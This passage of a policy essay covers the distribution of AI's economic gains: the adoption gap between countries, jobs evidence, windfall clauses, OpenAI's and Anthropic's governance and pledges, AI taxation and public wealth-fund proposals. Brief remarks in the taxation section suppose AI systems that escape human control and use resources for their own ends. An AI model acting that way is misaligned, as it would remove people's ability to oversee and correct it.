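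Microsoft attributes part of the growth in AI use in Asia to models' better performance in local languages. On one standard test, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. On a harder test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. The share of Japanese people using AI rose by 34% in less than a year. Developers had an obvious commercial reason to make their models better at Japanese, but they have much less reason to do this for languages whose speakers have little money.

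Cheaper models wouldn't remove the main barriers in the poorest places. About 90% of people in the North have internet access, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing the March figures for AI use by these shares gives rates of about 31% and 23% among people with access, so internet access accounts for roughly half of the gap. This is approximate because the internet figures cover people of all ages. In sub-Saharan Africa, some 900 million people are offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026. Somebody has to pay for electricity and a connection before price competition between AI companies can help them.

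### Early arrival and light use

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found a worrying historical pattern that closely fits these numbers. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), they studied 25 technologies that spread over the last two centuries. For each country, they estimated how long each technology took to arrive after its invention and how intensively people used it in the long run. A country with one telephone exchange in its capital has the telephone, but it gains far less than a country with a phone in every home.

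Poor countries waited much longer than rich ones for nineteenth-century technologies, but only a little longer for recent ones. However, the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used technologies was wider for newer ones. In their model, these two changes account for about 80% of the growth in the income gap between Western countries and the rest of the world since 1820.

With AI, the wait for access has almost disappeared. Anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT within days of its launch in November 2022, unless their government or OpenAI blocked it. But use is still very uneven. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, ChatGPT visits per internet user in May 2025 were nearly 50 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income countries, and 8 times as high as in lower-middle-income countries.

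This gap is far bigger than the ratio of 1.78 in Microsoft's figures. The World Bank counted visits to a single website and singled out the poorest countries, whereas Microsoft counted people who used any AI product at least once, and its Global South includes many middle-income countries. Web traffic also misses people who use a phone app. In April 2025 about 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 0.7% in low-income ones, a ratio of 34. Most of the fiftyfold gap in visits therefore came from people in the poorest countries not using ChatGPT at all, rather than from heavier use in rich countries.

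The AI companies' own records contain evidence on both sides. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index analysed about a million conversations with its model Claude and compared each country's share of use with its share of working-age people. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of working-age people, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher use on this measure. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so these figures probably exaggerate the gap between countries in their use of AI in general.

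OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), written with the Harvard economist David Deming, is more encouraging. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, and OpenAI reported that in May its use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Rapid growth was easier in the poorest countries because they started from almost nothing, but if use keeps growing that much faster there for several years, the gap in visits will shrink greatly.

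AI clearly matches the first half of Comin and Mestieri's pattern. The second half is about long-run use, which we can't judge from four years of data. Mobile phones also began as a rich-country product. The second half is plausible for AI because useful work with it requires skills and records that poor countries often lack. The World Bank warns that without these foundations, access will spread faster than meaningful adoption. About 23% of formal firms in India report using some form of AI, against 43% in the United States, and the gap is wider for advanced uses.

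The bank is still hopeful. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided their governments act quickly on power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends cheap, specialised tools that work by text message or voice call on a basic phone. These countries don't need to build huge models of their own, but the bank thinks importing foreign tools isn't enough. Its position leaves the development of AI to markets but gives governments a good deal to do.

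### Where the computers and the profits are

AI computing capacity is far more concentrated than AI use. In May 2025, Epoch AI's dataset of large AI computing clusters covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's total, and about 75% of the capacity in the dataset was in the United States and 15% in China. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and the World Bank considers only 5% of the region's data centres ready for AI.

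This hardly matters to someone who wants help with a tax form, because the answer can come from a server in Virginia. It matters more to a government that wants a service no foreign power can switch off, or that can't buy the best chips because of export controls. Markets may spread the use of AI very widely without changing who controls it.

Early profits went to whoever owned the scarcest input. In the year to January 2025, the chip designer Nvidia earned $73 billion on sales of $130 billion, while OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. These results partly support the market view. Competition kept OpenAI from earning a profit, and its users paid less than the service cost to provide. But much of what OpenAI and its rivals spent went to Nvidia, which had few competitors and earned far more than it needed to stay in business, an excess that economists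 call economic rent. Rivals will presumably try to compete this rent away, and Nordhaus's 20% a year is a reasonable benchmark for how fast it should shrink.

### Jobs and pay

Software development is the occupation where AI has changed the work most visibly, and the evidence from it so far supports the optimists. Developers sent 78% more batches of code to the online service GitHub in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reported that the number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record 2.2 million. By its figures, growth had slowed to about 4% a year by March 2026. Microsoft attributes the growth to customers ordering much more software as it gets cheaper. If a program costs half as much to write and customers want three times as many, total spending on programming rises by half. Microsoft accepts that it is too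 early to know the full effect.

Totals can also hide losses among particular groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of this, although the researchers tried to rule out shocks that hit whole firms.

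Chatbots seem to have had little effect on pay in Denmark, which keeps very detailed records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official data on hours and earnings. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects larger than 1% on either. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but very little of that turned into higher pay. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow change, but it counts against the expectation that wages will spread the gains. However, the data cover chatbots from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks without help.

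The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. This weakens the fear that AI will hit workers in poor countries first, at least for AI that works on text and images. Korinek and Stiglitz's warning was about the value of all cheap labour, including factory work, and robots threaten that more than chatbots do.

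### What would settle it

The two sides expect different numbers over the next few years. The cut-offs below are judgement calls, but choosing them in advance makes the results harder to explain away.

| Measure | Recent value | Would favour markets | Would favour deliberate sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users in the Global North as a multiple of the South | 1.78 (mid-2026) | Below 1.5 by 2029 | Above 2 by 2029 |
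| ChatGPT visits per internet user, high-income against low-income countries | Nearly 50 times (May 2025) | Below 10 times by 2029 | Above 30 times by 2029 |
| Delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones | About 3 months (October 2025) | Under a year | Over two years, or no new releases |
| Capital's share of income in rich countries | Historically 20–40% | Below 50%, with typical wages rising | Above 50%, with typical wages flat or falling |
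| Share of the surplus that innovators keep | 2.2% (1948–2001) | Below 5% | Above 20% |

Users' share of the surplus is the hardest to measure, because a free chatbot has no price to show what it is worth to them. Economists can ask people how much money they would accept to give it up for a month, then compare the total with the profits of AI developers and chip companies. Researchers who track demand through visits to ChatGPT would also need to count app use and rival services. Otherwise, a switch from the website to the phone app could look like a fall in demand.

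AI use could even out between countries while capital's share of income climbs past 50% and typical wages stagnate. Almost everyone would have a very capable AI assistant, but many would have trouble paying the rent. Cheaper AI would do little to fix that, and the remaining disagreement would be over who owns the companies and the machines.

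## The case for companies to commit their profits in advance

A company's owners can most easily agree to give away a fortune before they have one. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes that AI developers commit to donating money from enormous future profits while such profits are still a remote possibility. The commitment would apply only to profits that no company could earn without an economically transformative breakthrough. The money would benefit humanity broadly, especially people whom the breakthrough had harmed. For example, it could pay for retraining or support people who could no longer find work. O'Keefe and colleagues also hoped that this support would make people less likely to back drastic political responses to automation.

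### How the payment works

The clause measures a company's yearly profit as a share of world output. A fixed dollar threshold would eventually apply to ordinary firms, because inflation and growth push all profits up. The rates rise in brackets, as in an income tax, and each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

O'Keefe and colleagues' example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

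| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in this bracket | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $5,000 billion | 9.8% on average | $488.12 billion |

The 1% bracket raises little, but it lets everyone check that the clause works before large sums are at stake. The top rate is 50%, so the company always gains by earning more. The world economy is now roughly $120 trillion, so payments would start at a yearly profit of about $120 billion, and the 20% rate would start at about $1.2 trillion. Even today's most profitable companies would owe little or nothing.

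### Why an early promise costs little

To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching those profits by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. They took 10% off the value of a payment for each year of delay. The payments would then be worth $64.9 billion in 2019, or $649 million after allowing for the 99% chance that the firm never owes anything. That is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave away that year.

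The estimate depends heavily on how far away and how likely the windfall is. If it were ten years away instead of 41, and the chance 10% instead of 1%, the same clause would cost about $170 billion. But investors may care more about the share of the windfall the clause takes, which in this example is about a tenth however likely the windfall is.

The low expected cost also makes the commitment easier to defend legally. American directors must act in their company's interests, but courts usually defer to their judgement and have allowed donations that could plausibly benefit the company. Courts also judge a decision by what the directors could have known when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when one valuation put the company at only $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion,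 which would have been absurd pay in 2005, but nobody knew then what they would be worth. This defence weakens as the windfall becomes more likely. A board that signed today would be giving away much more in expectation, so it would need a better business reason.

### How a pledge could make a race safer

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack found one such reason. They started from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which firms race to build transformative AI and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest firm wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

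Suppose one of two firms leads by 0.2, on a scale where complete safety would set a firm back by 1. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to either firm, and seeing the other win without a disaster is worth 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which makes winning worth slightly less than 0.2. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the rival lets the leader win. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore stops at 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster.

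Now suppose that both firms pledge half the prize to good causes, and that each values a donated dollar at 80 cents. Winning is then worth less, and losing is worth more because the loser also cares about what the donations achieve. The rival has less reason to overtake, so the leader can be more careful.

| | No pledge | A tenth pledged | Half pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of winning without disaster | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
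| Value of losing without disaster | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 44% | 72% |
| Leader's expected gain | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Rival's expected gain | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

If both firms pledge half their profits, each can expect to earn more despite keeping a smaller share, because a disaster that would wipe out the profits goes from likely to unlikely. But the brackets in O'Keefe and colleagues' example took only about a tenth of the profit, and a pledge of that size hardly changes the danger. A clause meant to slow a race would have to take a much larger share than one meant to fund retraining.

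The result also requires firms to care about the causes they fund. If they valued a donated dollar at 20 cents, pledging half would still raise the chance of avoiding disaster to 48%, but the leader's expected gain would fall from 0.40 to 0.29, so the leader would refuse to sign. Bova and colleagues found that firms have more reason to sign when there are many competitors or when the competitors are closely matched, because those races are the most dangerous. Their model also assumes that safety always costs speed, that one firm wins, that a disaster hurts every firm equally, and that everyone signs.

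In Bova and colleagues' model, firms usually would not want to withdraw from the pledge after learning who is ahead, because even the leader does better with it. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can be completely safe anyway. The pledge costs that leader money and brings it no benefit. That leader is also the kind of winner that people who want to share AI's benefits worry about most. The model ends with the race, so it assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They have shown why firms might sign the pledge, but the problem of holding the winner to it remains.

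### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI came closer than any other leading developer to adopting a windfall clause. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in March 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money for computing. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above investors' caps would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company.

That control failed its first serious test in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Although the dispute wasn't about the cap, it suggested that a non-profit with every formal power would have trouble enforcing an expensive promise against the staff and investors it relied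 on.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the non-profit would also have given up control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but still replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

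At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It is now the largest charity in the US, according to a New York Times report summarized in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. Its wealth may soon be easier to spend, because in June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing (AP, 2026).

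Whether the public gained or lost by the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have let investors and staff collect $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $800 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps, but its 26% of the shares would be worth $208 billion. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, compared with $2.6 trillion in shares plus whatever the extra rights bring. On these figures, the caps are better for the non-profit once the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. The non-profit gained a share of OpenAI's value if the company is only ordinarily successful, but gave up much of its claim on extraordinary success, which was the reason for having caps.

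### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic has relied on rules about who runs the company and on gifts of shares. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects, and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty is legally binding, but it doesn't oblige the company to pay anyone, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

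A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement should keep the five trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Their special share carries no right to profits, so they can't send money to anyone themselves and can only appoint directors who might.

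The trust's control of the board is also weaker than it first appears. Before the listing, the founders received stock with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that this was the first time Anthropic's leaders had extra voting power. The founders can use it to elect three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. But for one of those four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and let employees vote instead, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That director and the founders' three would make a majority, which is presumably why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

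Shareholders may have another way to get around it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes terms under which a large enough majority of them could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. Outsiders can't easily check the current rule because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, as the pseudonymous blogger loops pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), shortly before the filing.

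Each of Anthropic's seven founders has separately pledged to give away 80% of their stake, together worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The founders have yet to settle the amounts, timing or recipients. They could give the money away without losing control, since each keeps a say over the founders' special share as long as they hold at least 2% of their original shares, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

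Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion in late November. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by a further 50% above a baseline. This resembles a windfall clause, because the public's percentage would rise with the company's success, but the additions are optional. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, which has announced no timetable for spending the money. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the fund's shares carry no votes except where the law requires them.

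Anthropic's employees have pledged perhaps $23 billion more, and the company matches their gifts with up to three shares for each share they donate. Much of this may go first to donor-advised funds, which don't have to pass on a minimum amount to working charities each year.

| Commitment | Does it bind? | Who chooses the beneficiaries? |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause (proposed) | Yes, as a contract | Not yet settled |
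| OpenAI's profit cap (2019–2025) | Yes, until OpenAI renegotiated it | The non-profit's board |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | The foundation owns them | The foundation's board |
| Anthropic's public benefit duty | Yes, but it requires no payment | Nobody |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic has set the shares aside but still controls them | Anthropic |
| Anthropic founders' 80% | No | Each founder |

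### Objections and replies

**Rivals may refuse to sign.** Investors could then move their money to those rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues aimed to keep signatories competitive, so under their brackets a company would owe almost nothing until its profits were immense. Bova and colleagues propose a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody is left paying alone. But a single refusal would cancel the whole agreement, and a state laboratory or a start-up founded next year might refuse. Bova and colleagues list competitors other than firms, and agreements across borders, among the problems they haven't solved. O'Keefe and colleagues' milder proposal is therefore more practical, but it does little to ease a race between developers.

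**A company can keep its profits below the threshold.** If the firm in the $5 trillion example split in half, each half would earn less than 1% of world output and owe $22.3 billion, so the total payment would fall from $488 billion to about $45 billion. A company could also spend its income before it counts as profit. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, and money spent that way becomes profit for chip makers and cloud companies, which may not have signed any commitment to share it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that careful drafting and monitoring can close some loopholes, but they concede that a contract can't stop a firm determined to break it. Pledging shares instead of profits avoids much of this problem, because a share rises in value even while the company reinvests everything it earns. But share prices are volatile. Canelakes calculated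 that Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and the matching gifts together lost $12 billion in value between the Thursday when Anthropic listed and the following Monday.

**Private donors would control money the public depends on.** AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes such as AI safety and global health. A displaced clerk in Ohio might choose other causes, but has no vote on how the money is spent. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but argue that the clause needs only the consent of individual firms, not a political majority, and leaves governments free to tax as well. If taxes and the clause together became too heavy a burden, a company could owe less under the clause. Their best reply is that most taxes stay in the country that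 collects them, while a clause can send money anywhere. That matters for people in poor countries, who would gain nothing from proposals to give the US government shares in AI companies.

But in the race model, firms are more willing to sign if they like the causes that will receive the money, so giving the public control over that money could make them less willing to sign.

### What would make a pledge enforceable

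Someone who loses when a company breaks its pledge must be able to sue it. "Humanity" can't sue, and in OpenAI's case the outsiders with real leverage were two state attorneys general, who are responsible for protecting charitable assets. A pledge could make the company owe the money to a charity, a group of governments or an international fund. The recipient would need its own income, its own lawyers and directors who don't also work for the company. When OpenAI restructured, nearly everyone on its foundation's board also sat on the company's board.

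The company shouldn't be able to change the terms without that party's agreement, even when it needs new investors. The terms would have to be public, apply to all the companies under common control, and bind any firm that buys the business or splits from it. Auditors would need access to the whole group's accounts.

Even under a well-drafted contract, a company pays only after the race is decided. It can avoid this delay by handing shares to a trustee beforehand, as in the remedy for the two racing states. Anthropic could do this with the shares it has already set aside, by moving its Public Benefit Fund to independent trustees under a published deed and making the optional additions mandatory. The trustees would then own 5% of the company outright, and Anthropic could get it back only with a court's help. A government could still seize the shares by changing the law, which no private contract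 can prevent.

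## The case for national taxes and public ownership

Governments can act without waiting for companies to promise to share their gains. In the US, they already collect about a quarter of national output in tax and spend much of it on pensions, health care and schools. People who think national governments have the tools they need would keep that system and change what it taxes, or have the public own part of the AI industry. Some change would be needed because rich countries depend heavily on taxing wages, and if machines do the work, revenue could shrink just as more people need support.

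### Taxing spending instead of wages

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) splits the transition into two stages. In stage 1, machines replace most human labour, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In stage 2, autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes.

In their model, a tax on wages can raise at most *s*/(1 + ε*s*) of output, where *s* is labour's share of output and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10% rise in take-home pay gets people to work about 5% more. The maximum is then 52% of output when labour earns 70% of output. If labour's share fell to 29%, the maximum would be 25%, which is what the US now collects from all its taxes together, and raising that much from wages would take a tax rate of nearly 90%. Output might have grown so much that the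 sum in dollars was still large, but a government that wanted to keep its share of the economy would need another tax.

For stage 1, Korinek and Lockwood choose a tax on consumption, such as the value-added tax (VAT) that most rich countries already have. With a 25% tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. If the owner saves the $100 for a year at 5% interest, it buys $84 worth, so the return on saving is still 5%. A 20% tax on the interest would cut that return to 4%, and people would build fewer machines. The consumption tax applies to existing wealth as well as new income, but only when people spend it.

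A flat tax on spending falls heavily on the poor unless the government gives the money back. In the model, the government returns it as an equal payment to everyone, which is in effect a basic income. Paying $1,000 a month to all 340 million Americans would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or an eighth of US output. Consumption is roughly two-thirds of output, so a further consumption tax of about 19% would cover the cost if people didn't spend less or evade it. Anyone who bought less than about $63,000 of goods and services a year would receive more than they paid in the new tax. The tax would be a very large increase by American standards, though several European countries have VAT rates above 19%.

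Taxes on AI itself are more popular than consumption taxes, and whether Korinek and Lockwood support them depends on who is using the AI. If a hospital buys robots or computing power to make treatment cheaper, taxing those purchases makes treatment more expensive. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore keep robot and compute taxes mainly for stage 2, but would use them earlier to supplement consumption taxes if those hit a limit. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that a language model produces, suits stage 1 as long as it applies to households and exempts businesses. The same is true of a tax on a robot cleaner's services.

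One exception is economic rent. Taxing it does no harm at any stage, so taxing a chip maker's monopoly profits makes sense even when taxing ordinary investment in chips does not. But rent is hard to tell from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. The other exception is a tax on robots, which Korinek and Stiglitz have argued could push inventors towards machines that make workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood accept this argument only while labour still has economic value.

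In stage 2 even a consumption tax would miss most of the economy, and the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best yearly tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If AI capital earned 20% a year, a 4% tax would still let it grow by about 15% a year, and the revenue would double every five years. But when they assume that people are less willing to put off consumption, the best rate with the same 20% return is about 11%.

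Weinzierl (2025), responding to an earlier draft in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, finds the tax changes less radical than they sound, since most rich countries already tax both consumption and capital. He worries more about people without work. He doubts that a basic income would keep a society healthy through mass displacement, and would rather use the revenue to top up pay for work that people find meaningful but the market doesn't reward. Korinek and Lockwood cite research with a narrower conclusion, that tying support to work makes sense only if jobs bring benefits people overlook when they choose for themselves, such as social ties or political stability. Weinzierl also thinks that taxing capital owners persuades everyone else that the system is legitimate, an effect the model leaves out.

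His best point about stage 2 is to ask why AI systems that have escaped human control would let anyone tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's stage 2 tax works only while people can still collect it. Stage 2 therefore serves more as a reason to secure a claim on AI's income well beforehand than as a plan.

### Spreading ownership before the profits arrive

Predistribution is one way to secure that claim. It changes who owns or can use productive assets before they generate income, whereas redistribution transfers income that people have already received. A country could set up a public wealth fund that holds shares for everyone, or give each person a capital account with their own shares.

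The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of AI, is among the groups that prefer shared ownership to later transfers. The reasoning resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites extended the vote. Legislators can cut a payment in any budget, and by the time AI profits are huge, the people who would have to pay will have plenty of money to lobby against it. Shares that people already own are harder to take away because courts protect them as property.

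Korinek and Lockwood also argue that owning shares is a form of insurance, because nobody knows how far AI will advance. Shares pay little if progress stalls and a lot if machines displace workers on a large scale, which is when wage taxes would fail. They recommend setting up wealth funds and capital accounts, among other measures, before stage 1 begins.

But broad ownership lasts only if people keep their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people sold their vouchers cheaply, often because they needed the money. A small group ended up with much of Russian industry. A law can forbid early sales, but it would also stop families from selling when they can't pay the rent.

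The US already has such accounts. Treasury has opened a "Trump Account" for every eligible child under 18 with a valid Social Security number, according to Newsroom America's *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026). It adds $1,000 for children born from 2025 to 2028. On 1 December, the White House announced that the total had passed $9 billion (*Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*, 2026). Much of that is charity, including $6.25 billion from the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell, who put $250 into each of 25 million accounts.

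Parents still have to claim the accounts, and IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Michael Dell Urges US Parents to Claim $250 Trump Accounts* (2026) reported in late November that over 90% of the accounts Dell funded remained unclaimed. *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which also develops AI, promised one share of its stock to every *active* account, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, will match the gift. Children whose parents never download the app will get neither share, and those parents are presumably not keen investors.

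The sums are also small compared with a wage. An account with $1,000 growing at 5% a year above inflation would be worth about $2,400 after 18 years and could then pay out $120 a year. To pay $20,000 a year at the same rate, it would need $400,000. Accounts can spread ownership of AI, but gifts or taxes have to fund them first.

### The American proposals of 2026

In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could buy shares in AI companies and in the firms that use AI, then pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI developers to work out where the money would come from. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's paper also recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate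 taxes on AI earnings.

In a more specific proposal, Altman suggested that companies above a certain size give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund kept them all, the public would own 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28. Altman's levy would therefore slowly reach the stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wants at once.

*OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) dismissed OpenAI's April paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), as marketing by a company preparing to sell shares. That criticism has some force because the paper gives no figures for who would pay what. The paper describes its ideas as "early and exploratory", and by June OpenAI had collected over 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants.

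Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, followed in June with a plan for three levels of unemployment. At around 5%, it would give more people capital accounts and allow the accounts, previously limited to index funds, to hold stakes in AI companies. It would also pay for retraining and insure workers against falling wages. At 10%, the priority would be larger unemployment benefits, with extra help for the hardest-hit industries and incentives for firms to automate gradually. If unemployment exceeded any level on record, the government would have to replace the incomes of much of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income or a wealth fund. Amodei suggested funding a basic income with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

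Scaling the response to the damage avoids spending trillions on a crisis that may not come. But it delays the hardest negotiation until the owners of AI would be richest and workers would have the least leverage. Anthropic said it would help fund the measures, but the only sums it named were $200 million for research and $150 million for fellowships.

Sanders's plan is much more specific. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. Any company with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI models, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics would have to issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund owned half the company. Firms with other lines of business would first have to split off the AI part. The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the commissioners would vote the fund's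 shares and put representatives on company boards.

The companies would pay no cash, but every existing owner's percentage stake would halve. Those owners include founders, pension savers and the charities that are supposed to share AI's gains. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, for example, would fall from 26% to 13%.

Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but the bill would also apply whenever a company issued more shares. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the fund has taken its half, and it wants to raise $10 billion by selling shares. It must give the fund a free share for each one it sells, so the fund owns half of any value the new money creates. The $10 billion must therefore add $20 billion to the company's value for the existing private owners to break even. Companies would borrow or reinvest profits instead where they could, but a start-up with no profits and few assets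 could do neither. Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning favours a levy on existing wealth, because owners can't avoid it by deciding not to build that wealth. They also warn that such a levy looks like expropriation, and that investors will fear another.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, put the first yearly payment at more than $1,000 per person, or 5% of $7 trillion divided among 340 million people. The fund couldn't sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, though he admitted that many AI firms make no profit. Large American companies pay dividends of little more than 1% of their share price. At a 1.2% yield, the fund would receive $84 billion a year, or about $250 per person.

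President Trump likes public stakes too. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he said in June the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make the public partners in "this revolution". Vice President JD Vance said Trump prefers equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake*. The administration had already turned federal grants to the chip maker Intel into a 9.9% stake. Trump also ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but sixteen months later no fund existed, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026).

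In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, with other developers expected to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* valued the stake at over $40 billion and described the talks as conceptual. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the shares might go into Trump Accounts. Divided among all Americans, the stake would be worth a one-time $125 or so per person. If every company in the industry gave 5%, each person's portion would be about $2,000, using Sanders's figure of $14 trillion for the industry's value. That would be enough to pay each person roughly $100 a year.

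| Proposal | Who pays | Who owns | Who receives | Who misses out | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not settled | A public fund | Every citizen | Non-citizens | Discussion paper |
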